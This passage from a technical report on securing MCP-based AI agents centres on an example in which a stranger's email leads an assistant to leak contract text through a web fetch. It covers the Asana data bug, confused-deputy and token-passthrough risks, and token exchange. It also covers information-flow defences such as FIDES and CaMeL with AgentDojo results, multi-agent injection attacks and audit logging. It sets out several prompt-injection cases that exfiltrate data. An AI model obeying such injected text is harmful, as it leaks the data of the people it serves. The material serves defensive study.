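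The new version has a second piece of state that the server should treat with the same suspicion. When a tool needs the user's confirmation partway through, the server now returns a question and a block of text recording its progress. The client sends back the answer and the block. In the maintainers' example, the question is whether to delete three files, and the block is a simple encoding of a step number and the three file names. Anyone can decode it, so a dishonest client could get approval to delete three files and return a block listing others. A server that trusts the returned text would then be deceived, as Pik warns. The server can prevent this by signing the block before sending it and checking the signature when it comes back.

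### Asana's fault

Asana, which sells project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their project data from AI applications. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one company's information to MCP users at other companies. UpGuard (2025), a security firm, reconstructed the events from Asana's notice to customers, which said that no hack had occurred. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or seen another company's data.

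Permissions limited the exposure to the projects, tasks and other items that an MCP user could access. TechRadar noted that for a company that runs large projects in Asana, this could still include discussions and uploaded files. The bug appears to have been in the first release and, if so, lasted 34 days.

Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. Its public status page described the 5 June interruption as maintenance and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day Asana notified customers, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The server returned on 17 June with every connection reset, so customers had to reconnect manually, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025).

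Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, Lyons reported for The Register. Outsiders can't tell whether a session identifier, a missing ownership check or something else caused it, so the case doesn't settle the argument about handles. It does show that an established software company can release an MCP server that fails to isolate customers from one another, and take a month to notice.

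It also left customers dependent on Asana's records, because a customer's own systems would not show that another company's assistant had read its data. Asana let customers request logs for their MCP users and asked them to delete any other company's data they had received. But their agents might already have copied that data into conversations, saved notes or documents, which Asana could not search.

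### The confused deputy

In the Asana case, a server may have shown data to the wrong user, but in the renewal, the contract leaked even though every system served the right user. Security researchers call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could also have the compiler write debugging output to a file of their choice, and one customer supplied the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

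The customer had no right to access that file, and the compiler's work did not require it. The compiler was a confused deputy because it held authority from both the operators and the customer and had no way to specify which it was using for a given request.

The assistant is in the same position. The manager supplies the authority to open the contract, and the stranger's email supplies the web address, but nothing in the request for call 5 shows which part came from whom. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security firm Cato Networks against the MCP server of Atlassian, whose products handle support tickets. An outsider submits a ticket containing instructions, an employee asks an AI tool to process it, and the tool carries out the instructions with the employee's privileges. The stolen data can go back into the outsider's own ticket, which he is entitled to read.

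Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't have produced one for the billing records. For an agent, the equivalent would be to give each piece of text only the authority of the person who wrote it, so that the stranger's email could cause only actions the stranger was allowed to take himself. This is difficult because the model mixes the texts, and because the manager often wants the assistant to act on an outsider's email. For example, answering a customer who asks for the current payment terms requires someone to open the contract.

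The deputy problem can also arise before an agent makes any calls, when a user grants permission. Some MCP servers act as proxies, connecting many AI applications to another company's service. The proxy may look like a single application to that service, whichever client is using it. Suppose the manager approves the proxy once, and the service stores a cookie in her browser so that she needn't approve it again. An attacker can then register his own application with the proxy and send her a link. When she clicks it, the service finds the cookie, skips the approval screen and issues an authorization code, which the proxy's reply delivers to the attacker. He exchanges the code for a token that lets him act as the manager.

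The Model Context Protocol requires such proxies to ask for the user's consent separately for each client application, before involving the outside service. The consent page must name the application and show where the proxy will send the credentials.

### Why a server may not pass its token along

An MCP server often provides access to another system. In call 4, the assistant queries the customer database through an MCP server. MCP forbids that server from forwarding the manager's token to the database unchanged, a practice it calls token passthrough, although this would be the simplest design.

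A token normally names its audience, the system that is supposed to accept it. Passthrough works only if one of the systems receiving the token ignores the audience. If the MCP server and the database both accept the same token, other systems might too, and an attacker who steals it from the least secure of them can use it in the rest.

Passthrough also makes the logs less reliable. The MCP server may be unable to read a token issued for another system, in which case it can't identify the client that is calling. The database's log may show a request as coming from the manager's application when the MCP server sent it. Model Context Protocol gives this as one reason for the ban, since investigators need to know which program did what.

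Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to state which server it wants a token for, which supports the rule that a server accepts only tokens issued for it. To get data from the system behind it, the server must use a separate token issued for that system. In the second version of Asana's MCP server, for example, tokens for MCP applications work only with that server, so a thief can't use one with Asana's ordinary programming interface.

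### A token that names two parties

The second token has to come from somewhere, and it should still show that the manager is behind the request. One established method is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues specified in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), also known as RFC 8693. MCP doesn't require it, but it fits the problem well. For call 4 it would work as follows:

1. The assistant calls the MCP server with a token issued for that server. The token identifies the manager as the user and the assistant as the program acting for her.
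2. The MCP server checks the token, then sends it to an authorization server that the database trusts. It adds proof of its own identity and asks for a token for the database.
3. The authorization server decides whether this MCP server may act for this manager. If so, it issues a new token.
4. The database checks the new token and applies the manager's permissions.

The main contents of the new token might look like this:

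```json
{
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "sales-manager",
  "scope": "contacts.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "contacts-mcp-server",
    "act": { "sub": "renewal-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The `aud` field names the audience, and `sub` names the subject, the person whose authority the request uses. The `act` field names the actor, the program now making the request, and an `act` nested inside another names the program before it. Under the standard, the database should base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information, so they are useful mainly in logs.

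The standard calls this delegation. Token exchange also permits impersonation, where the new token names the manager but omits the actor, so the database can't distinguish the assistant from the manager. A company that wants agents to appear in its logs therefore has to request delegation.

MCP has a weaker way of identifying programs than the actor field in a token. Clients should now include their name and version number in each request, but they fill these in themselves, so a malicious program can call itself the renewal assistant. The authorization server signs the actor field, and the database can verify the signature.

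### What the logs say about the five calls

Many companies skip all of this and give the assistant one shared account for everyone, here called `ai-assistant`, often because it takes a single form to set up. This choice changes what each system can record.

| Call | Token the assistant needs | Log entry with a shared account | Log entry with a delegated identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search mailbox | Read access to mail | `ai-assistant` searched the manager's mailbox | The assistant, for the manager, searched her mailbox |
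| 2. Open email | The same token | `ai-assistant` opened a message | The assistant, for the manager, opened a message |
| 3. Open contract | Read access to files | `ai-assistant` opened the contract | The assistant, for the manager, opened the contract |
| 4. Read contacts | Read access to contact records | `ai-assistant` read 40 records | The assistant, for the manager, read 40 records |
| 5. Fetch web address | None | No entry in the first three systems | No entry in the first three systems |

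If 200 employees use the assistant, any of them could have triggered the shared account's log entry for call 4. An investigator would have to match the entry's timestamp to the application's own records, which becomes unreliable when several people are working at once.

The shared account has a worse effect on permissions. It must be able to read whatever any of the 200 employees might need, so the database can't apply the manager's role to her request. Even if she may see only 40 of 10,000 records, the database will return all 10,000 to the assistant on request. The application has to enforce her limits instead, and the wording of an email might lead the model to request records she may not see. Hardy's compiler had the same problem because it had broad authority of its own and took requests from people with much less.

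In a third arrangement, the agent uses the manager's own token, with no actor named in it. The database can then enforce her role, but the log attributes the agent's reads to her. She could have to explain a disclosure she knew nothing about, and she would have trouble proving that she didn't know.

Delegation gives the best entries of the three, and it lets a company set stricter limits for the assistant than for the manager. The database could allow her to export a thousand contacts while limiting the assistant to fifty at a time. However, a delegated entry doesn't include the email, because even this token doesn't record what prompted the request.

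Call 5 doesn't need a token because the website is public. Unless the company logs its outgoing requests, the only record certain to exist outside the application belongs to the stranger. So a company could adopt token exchange everywhere and still have no identity attached to the call that caused the damage.

### Permissions that outlive the task

The five calls take perhaps ten minutes, but the permissions they use usually last much longer. Applications often receive a refresh token alongside the access token, which lets them obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. If the manager's approval remains valid for 90 days, the assistant can read her mailbox for about 13,000 times as long as the task requires.

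Anyone who steals a token in that time can use it. Model Context Protocol warns that attackers may find tokens in a client's storage or in a server's caches and logs, and that their requests will look legitimate. In 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, in this way. The guidance recommends short-lived access tokens. It also requires authorization servers to replace each refresh token when it is used by an application that can't keep a secret, such as one installed on a user's computer. A log meant to help investigators should identify the token an agent used without containing the token itself.

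Handles can outlast the task too, and Alexander says they outlive connections by design. He recommends stating how long an item lasts in the description of the tool that creates it, for instance "expires after 24 hours idle", so that the model can see it. Expiry won't catch every change in permissions, though. If the manager moves to another department on Wednesday, her draft may still exist on Thursday, and the server should refuse her access to it because her permissions have changed. It will do so only if it checks them on each request.

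The company could reduce the danger further by issuing a token for this renewal alone, limited to one customer's folder and contact records and valid for an hour. But the assistant may discover halfway through that the contract refers to an agreement stored elsewhere, and have to ask for more access. If the manager has to approve six such requests, she may start approving them without reading them. The July 2026 version of MCP clarifies how permissions build up when a client asks for more partway through, but the company still has to decide when to take them away.

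Newer standards work focuses more on the company's control over its employees' connections. MCP now has an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which links access to the identity system a company already uses for its staff. Copes writes in *MCP is now stateless* that an administrator can define which MCP servers employees may reach, and access can follow them as they join, change roles or leave. The client, the server and both the authorization and identity services must all support the extension. That may take time, since these relationships can span several systems and organisations, as Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

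The extension should help when someone leaves in March and their assistant's token still works in June. It wouldn't have helped the manager, who was a current employee with a legitimate task. She had asked for one customer's renewal, so even a token limited to that customer and to one hour would have given the assistant access to the contract. The assistant needed only a few minutes to read the contract and send part of it away.

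## Labels that follow data through a conversation

An access token controls what an agent can read, but not where the data goes next. Information-flow control restricts where it can go. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps the label attached as the agent uses the data, and checks it against the destination before any data leaves. The mathematics goes back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning, and researchers have been applying it to agents since about 2024.

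### Secrecy, integrity and the rule for combining them

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft give every piece of data two labels. The secrecy label, which they call confidentiality, records who may read the data. In the simplest version, it is either "public" or "secret". The integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or altered the data, and is either "trusted" or "untrusted". Integrity matters because untrusted text can do harm even if it isn't sent anywhere. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) stresses that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of data as well as from its content.

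When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more secret of the two secrecy labels and the less trusted of the two integrity labels:

(trusted, secret) + (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

Labels that work this way form a lattice, so any two labels have a least upper bound, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Here (trusted, public) is at the bottom and (untrusted, secret) is at the top. Neither (trusted, secret) nor (untrusted, public) is stricter than the other, so combining them gives the top label.

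A company usually wants finer distinctions than "public" and "secret". A secrecy label can instead list the people who may read the data. Combining two labels keeps only the names on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced a particular sentence, so the software assumes they all did and gives everything the model writes the combined label of its whole context.

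Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic ones:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may act only if the decision to act, and the inputs it uses, come from trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data somewhere only if everyone who can read it there has the right to read it.

For a tool that sends data out, a company can require both policies or accept either one. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept either one in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They reason that if nothing untrusted has entered the context, an injected instruction can't have caused the release.

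### The five calls with labels attached

| Call | Label of the result | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the mailbox | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| 2. Open the outside email | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| 3. Open the contract | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |
| 4. Read the contact records | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |
| 5. Fetch the outside address | No result, because the software refuses the call | Untrusted, secret |

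The model writes the web address for call 5 from a context that is untrusted and secret, so the address is untrusted and secret too. The website is a public destination, and the call fails both policies. The software doesn't have to recognise the passage in the email as an attack. It also doesn't have to find the contract's wording in the address, because a reworded contract has the same label as the original.

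The table's label for call 1 is lenient. Outsiders write the subject lines of their own emails, and the list of the manager's correspondents is private, so a strict labeller would mark that result untrusted and secret. The context would then have the strictest possible label after one call.

Labels also reflect the order of events. The email, the contract and the fetch can come in six orders. With the labels in the table, a company that requires the fetch to satisfy either policy refuses it only in the two orders where it comes after both the email and the contract. A company that requires both policies refuses it in four, including the two harmless orders where the assistant has seen only the email or only the contract before the fetch.

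The milder choice, which allows an action if it satisfies either policy, protects well against outsiders but poorly against the agent's own mistakes. If an agent reads a salary spreadsheet and carelessly emails the figures to a distribution list, the trusted-action policy allows the email because the agent has read nothing untrusted.

For any of this to work on Thursday, the application has to save the label with the conversation. A memory store has to keep labels too. Costa and colleagues give anything a tool writes the combined label of the call, its inputs and the data the tool read. Under that rule, a note planted by an email in March would still be untrusted in June. This would keep data from losing its label in memory, but a session that loads the note would be untrusted before the manager had asked for anything.

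### The reply that the customer never gets

Suppose the customer asks when the renewal will arrive, and after call 4 the assistant tries to answer "On Friday". The software refuses to send the answer, even though it contains nothing from the contract, because the model wrote it from a context that is untrusted and secret, and the customer is outside the company.

Reader lists are only of limited help. Suppose the manager and the stranger may read the email; the manager, the legal team and the customer may read the contract; and the manager and the sales team may read the contact records. Only the manager is on all three lists, so once the assistant has read all three sources, it can send its answer only to her, even though the customer has a signed copy of the contract.

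Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about building labels into real products, describes a case where the same intersection of reader lists gives the result everyone would want. Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but mustn't see them yet. The emails' reader lists are {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco}, so after reading both, the agent can write only for Alex. It can't send Marco the figures, or anything else, on its own.

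Costa and colleagues measured how this affects an agent's ability to complete tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack). They gave an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o a single label for its whole context and turned on the checks. With no attacker present, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack. The share hardly changed in travel booking, because the policies let many of the tools there run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks.

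One remedy is to keep strict data out of the context of the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL and FIDES both store the data in variables, which the model can refer to by name without receiving their contents.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading anything

Google DeepMind researchers presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 design by Willison, who reviewed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Willison's design splits the agent's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools.

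The DeepMind researchers found a weakness in this approach. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the hole by tracking each value. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs the program, recording which values came from which. For the renewal, the program might look like this:

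```python
emails = search_and_open("contract renewal")
contract = open_file("customer contract")
contacts = read_contacts("customer")
draft = quarantined_model("Draft a renewal", emails, contract, contacts)
save_draft(draft)
send_email(to=customer_address,
           body="We will send your renewal on Friday.")
```

The manager supplied `customer_address` in her request. The program has no line that fetches a web page, and the email can't add one, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. The stranger's passage may still affect the wording of the draft. Because `draft` derives from the emails and the contract, it is untrusted and secret, and the interpreter would stop the program from sending it to an unapproved address. The program can send the sentence about Friday because it comes from the manager's request alone.

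The drawback is that the privileged model must plan every step in advance. Data can determine which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a call. If the contract turns out to mention a subsidiary, the assistant can look it up only if the program already includes that lookup.

Willison quotes the DeepMind paper as claiming that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later reruns support this for attacks, but not for ordinary work. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL against 629 attacks. None succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) also found no successful attacks, and a completion rate of 29.97%. Microsoft's undefended agent completed 70% or more in every setting, though the comparison is rough because the models and set-up differed. Each rerun paper promotes a rival defence. *SecureClaw* reports that its own system completed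 59 harmless tasks, while 4 of the 629 attacks succeeded.

Kolluri and colleagues give a more favourable figure, citing the original CaMeL and FIDES papers for a loss of up to 30% in task completion. Both the policies and the split between the models contribute to the loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks and found that switching on its policy checks halved the number it completed.

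CaMeL also processes and generates much more text than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output on the median AgentDojo task, more than for any other defence it compared. CaMeL used the most text in the *AgentSys* tests too, with 6.09 million tokens against 3.25 million for AgentSys.

### FIDES hides data until the planner needs it

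FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the ordinary agent loop. The planner, the model that chooses tool calls, still picks one call at a time and can change course. What differs is how results reach it:

1. A tool returns a result with a label on each field, such as the sender, date and body of an email.
2. If a field's label is stricter than the context's, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
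3. The planner can pass that name to another tool. The software fills in the value just before the call and checks its label.
4. If the planner needs to know something about a hidden value, it can put a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for instance to yes or no.
5. If that isn't enough, the planner can open the variable. The context then takes on the variable's label, with all the restrictions that follow.

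In the renewal, the body of the outside email would stay hidden from the planner, which could ask whether the email requests a change to the contract and get back "yes". The sender might cause that answer to be wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain a web address. The answer carries one bit of information, and a company can decide to let one untrusted bit influence an action without allowing a whole untrusted paragraph to do so.

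With GPT-4o and no attacker, the agents completed these shares of the AgentDojo tasks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers much of the task completion lost to the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8% to 16%. Some of the remaining failures are by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, and a system built to guard against attacks in files has to refuse.

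To test security, the researchers paired each ordinary task with every attacker's goal in the same setting. Without checks, 152 of these attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. They used one standard type of attack, so the measurement alone would be weak evidence of security. But the result follows mainly from the rule, which blocks a forbidden call however persuasive the text that prompted it.

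The 21 attacks show that hiding data isn't enough by itself, because a planner that is free to open a variable sometimes will. In the tests, the software hid fields only because they were untrusted. The design also allows it to hide fields because they are secret, and allows the planner to restrict the form of the quarantined model's answers, but the tests used neither feature. The researchers didn't measure the overhead, though they note that each question to the quarantined model adds a turn. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), such methods have enough runtime overhead to limit their use in agents that must respond quickly.

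### When a person releases the data

The manager will sometimes want to send confidential terms to an outsider to renew a contract, so any usable system must let a person override a label. Lowering a secrecy label is called declassification, and raising an integrity label is called endorsement.

Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, handles trust and secrecy differently. For trust, it can ask the user to endorse a whole document. In their example, a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing an action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking about each one. The researchers left out an equivalent for secrecy because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, so the user has to approve each outgoing call.

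This seems right for the renewal, because the manager may be willing to show the prices only to the customer's lawyer. Changing the label from "secret" to "public" would let anyone see them. A good approval request would show her the text, the recipient, and the fact that the assistant had read a stranger's email before writing the text. Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages looks up the channel's members and lists those who would gain access to something they couldn't read before.

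Requests like this protect her only if she reads them. The DeepMind researchers list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations, and Willison describes it as a state in which people say yes to everything. He notes that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, had fallen for a phishing email a month earlier while jet-lagged. After approving twenty harmless replies on Monday, including "On Friday", the manager may not read the twenty-first request, which could be call 5. Over-restriction wastes her time, and each unnecessary refusal that turns into a request also makes her a little less likely to read the next one.

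Kolluri and colleagues count approvals as well as completed tasks. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to labels because an undefended agent in real use would have to ask for approval before every consequential action. On AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, such an agent needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced the number to 32, and using FIDES reduced it to 19. With no approvals allowed, the undefended agent completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

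That argument is strong for a company that already asks its staff to approve everything, but weaker if the company asks for no approvals. The experiment also had no human participants. The researchers assumed that users would approve every legitimate call and reject every malicious one, so their figures measure how often an agent would interrupt someone, not how well that person would decide.

### Meta's Rule of Two

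A company may not want to track labels at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a much simpler test, which builds on the lethal trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, which usually means that a person approves its actions. The third property is broader than the trifecta's because it includes changing state. For example, an agent that deletes the customer database would fall under the rule even if it sent no data to anyone.

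The renewal assistant has all three properties, and the company could remove any one of them. It could let the assistant read email only from approved senders, deny it access to the contract, or require approval for anything it sends out. Meta also suggests letting the agent visit only web addresses that come from trusted sources, and none that it has composed itself. That restriction would suit call 5 well.

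The rule can also let an agent gain one property after it gives up another. For example, the assistant could do its web research first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens the contract. This is a crude form of label tracking in which the whole session has one label and the change can't be reversed.

A developer can apply the Rule of Two by looking at a list of tools, without an interpreter or a label on every field. But the rule is even less able than a single context label to distinguish a harmless reply from a leak, because it is based on what the agent could do, not what the agent has read. It also defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, but if a memory store is attached, that window may contain instructions from an old email from the start. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary precautions such as minimal permissions, and acknowledges that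 a design can satisfy it and still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Where the guarantee ends

The checks depend on the labels being accurate. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, though they note that someone may have shared it more widely. Microsoft and GitHub extended GitHub's MCP server to label everything in a private repository as trusted. This is a sensible default, but if an employee pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the stranger's text also counts as trusted. FIDES and CaMeL also both assume that tool descriptions are honest, so the malicious spell-checker that collected conversation histories would be outside the scope of their defences.

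Somebody also has to write the policies. For each tool on a new server, Microsoft's experimental gateway needs a description of its output, a function that works out the labels, and a policy. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still finds such policies hard to think through.

Labels protect data only while it stays inside the software that tracks them. Microsoft's prototype for GitHub's command-line assistant doesn't yet cover all tools or support other MCP servers. If the assistant saves a confidential contract through a tool that drops labels and reads it back through another tool, the contract may come back marked public.

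The same thing can happen between two agents that are each secure. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. One agent fetched the data, which contained an injected instruction. A second put the resulting summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well. The attack shows that securing each agent with CaMeL does not guarantee that the connected system is secure. On the researchers' multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced this to 0.0%, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

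Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL. It updates labels only on the path a program takes, so when a secret causes the program to skip a step, the omission can reveal the secret without changing any label. They also object that FIDES relaxes its tracking in ways that are hard to audit, since a reviewer can't distinguish an intended exception from a leak. They propose instead a small programming language with machine-checked proofs, in which every exception is an explicit instruction. An agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

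Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder still to protect, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. The same click might close a window or confirm a payment. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out branches for whatever might appear on the screen. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and injected text could no longer add actions. But someone who controlled part of a web page could still mislead the model that reads the screen, steering the agent into a branch that the plan already allowed.

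Labels don't make permitted content accurate, either. An email can still distort the draft that goes to the manager, for instance by causing the quarantined model to leave out a price increase. Every check will pass because the manager is allowed to read the draft.

Permitted actions can also reveal secrets that they don't contain. Suppose the company lets the planner learn only whether the contract expires this month, and the planner visits a competitor's public price page only if it does. The page's address contains no contract data, but anyone who can see the visit learns that the contract is expiring. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee, which covers the data in a call but not what an observer can infer from the choice of calls, because covering both would in effect ban public actions after the planner had read any secret data.

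Labels can fail to prevent disclosure through aggregation in much the same way. In the example of the expense report that suggested an employee was looking for another job, reader lists would have prevented the disclosure if his calendar and searches were marked as readable only by him. But if his manager already had the right to see each item, her name would be on every list, and the check would allow her to see the conclusion.

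## What counts as access, and what a session log must record

After the contract renewal, the company may have to tell people that their data was accessed. The assistant read 40 contact records and sent none of them outside the company, but it did send part of the contract. The company has 40 people to inform if "accessed" means "read", and none if it means "disclosed", though it would then owe the customer an explanation about the contract. A log helps only if it records reading and disclosure separately.

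### Five events called access

| Event | In the renewal | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 37 messages fit the mailbox search | The mail system |
| Return | The mail system sends back 12 of them | The mail system, a gateway or the application |
| Context entry | The application puts the 12 into the text it sends to the model | The application |
| Influence | The passage in the outside email leads to call 5 | Nobody directly |
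| Onward transfer | Call 5 carries part of the contract to an outside site | The application or a gateway |

A tool can return an item that never enters the context. The application may cut a long contract to fit, or keep it in a variable as FIDES does. An item returned once can also enter the context many times, because the application resends earlier results. When it resends the outside email on Thursday, the mailbox log does not record it.

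An investigator has to infer influence, and the strength of the evidence varies. The web address in call 5 appears in the stranger's email and nowhere else in the context. That is about the strongest evidence an investigator will get that the email influenced the call. It is much harder to tell whether the contact records affected the draft's wording. An investigator could run the model again without the records and compare the drafts, but models often give different answers to the same input, so the comparison needs many runs. It also needs the exact context, which compaction may have destroyed. If an investigator asks the model why it fetched the page, the answer is newly generated text and not a record of what happened.

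Onward transfer is partly observable. Software can record the exact text that was sent, but if the model reworded the contract, someone still has to judge whether that text came from the contract.

### The fields of one record

A useful record of a tool call needs about a dozen fields. The table shows their values for the call that opened the contract and the call that leaked it.

| Field | Call 3 | Call 5 |
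|---|---|---|
| User | Sales manager | Sales manager |
| Agent | Renewal assistant, with its version | Renewal assistant, with its version |
| Permission used | Read access to files | None, since the site is public |
| Trace identifier | `4bf9`, call 03 | `4bf9`, call 05 |
| Time | 09:14:09 | 09:14:20 |
| Tool | `open_file` | `fetch_page` |
| Resource and sensitivity | Contract 207, version 6, confidential | Outside web page, untrusted |
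| Amount returned | 31,000 characters | 600 characters |
| Destination and amount sent | File store, 12 characters | Outside site, 1,150 characters |
| Decision | Allowed by her role | Allowed by default |
| Outcome | Success | Success |

It is easy to forget to record how much data the agent sent, because "data access" suggests data coming in. Without that figure, call 5 would look like just a 600-character read of a public page.

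The decision and the outcome need separate fields because a permitted call can still fail. The log should also keep refused calls, since an investigator could learn a lot from three refused fetches before a successful one. It needs the resource's version number and its sensitivity label at the time of the call, because someone may later edit or relabel the contract. If the application tracks information-flow labels, it can add the context's label, which for call 5 would be "untrusted, secret".

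The agent's name should come from a verified token where possible. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes the names that MCP clients give themselves as suitable for display, logging and debugging, but not for security decisions. Microsoft has added fields to its identity logs that mark an account as an agent and identify the blueprint, or template, behind it. Microsoft notes that several agents may share a blueprint.

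It is harder to decide whether to record the content itself. The full web address in call 5 is the best evidence of the leak, but it contains contract text, so logging it puts a second copy of confidential terms where every log administrator can read them. One compromise is to keep the text in a separate store with tighter access and put only a digest in the main log. A digest is a short value computed from the text that changes if the text changes. An investigator who suspects that a passage leaked can compute its digest and compare it with the one in the log. A digest protects a long passage well, but not a phone number, because anyone can compute the digests of all possible phone numbers and look for a match.

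### Three places to record a call

The agent application runs the loop, so it can record context entries, model calls and the user's approvals. For an agent that handles technical incidents, Microsoft lists log events for each tool call with its input and output, for handoffs between agents, and for the user's decisions on proposed actions. But the application has no record of what happens inside the mail system, such as the 25 messages that matched and stayed there, or of what anyone does without using the application. An attacker who takes over the application may also control its log.

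A gateway is a service that tool calls pass through on their way to the servers. It can apply one format to every application that uses it, and it can refuse calls as well as record them. Since July 2026, MCP requests over the web must carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, and Model Context Protocol says that gateways can authorize requests from these headers alone. Servers must reject a request whose headers disagree with its body, so the headers are fairly dependable. But a gateway that logs only the headers would record that the assistant called `open_file`, not that it opened the contract, so for an audit it has to read the body too. The gateway also has no record of the context, or of calls to tools built into the application that don't pass through it.

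The system that holds the data can record every request it receives and which contacts or other data it returned, even when a request bypasses both the application and the gateway. If a thief uses the assistant's stolen token directly, this may be the only log in the company with an entry. But the system can't record why the assistant requested the contacts or what it did with them. No internal system holds the page that call 5 requested, so the company has no such log for that call.

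A company that can afford only one of the three should probably start with the application, because it is the only place where the email, the contract and the fetch appear together. That is less practical when employees use many AI products, some of which keep poor logs or none, and a gateway then gives more even coverage.

### A trace identifier in an MCP request

To combine the three, something in each log has to show which entries belong to the same task. W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a value for this purpose. MCP requests can carry it in a field called `_meta`, which holds information about the request. The MCP specification gives this example:

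```text
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The four parts are a version number, a 16-byte trace ID, an 8-byte ID for the parent step and some flags, according to DZone, a site for software developers. The trace ID stays the same for the whole task, while the parent ID changes with each step and so identifies the call that led to an entry.

For the renewal, the application's own code creates a trace ID when the manager makes her request and attaches it to all five calls, without involving the model. An MCP server can then pass the ID to the database behind it. According to Model Context Protocol, this lets one trace follow a call from the user's application through the server to whatever the server calls next. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that this also works when the server runs on the user's own computer, because the ID travels inside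 the message and not in a web header.

Developers were already passing trace context through MCP before the standard mentioned it. The proposal that added it to the standard mainly fixed the field's name as `traceparent`. Without a fixed name, according to Model Context Protocol, one developer might have used `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and another `traceparent`, and their logs wouldn't have matched.

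There are some limits to what this achieves:

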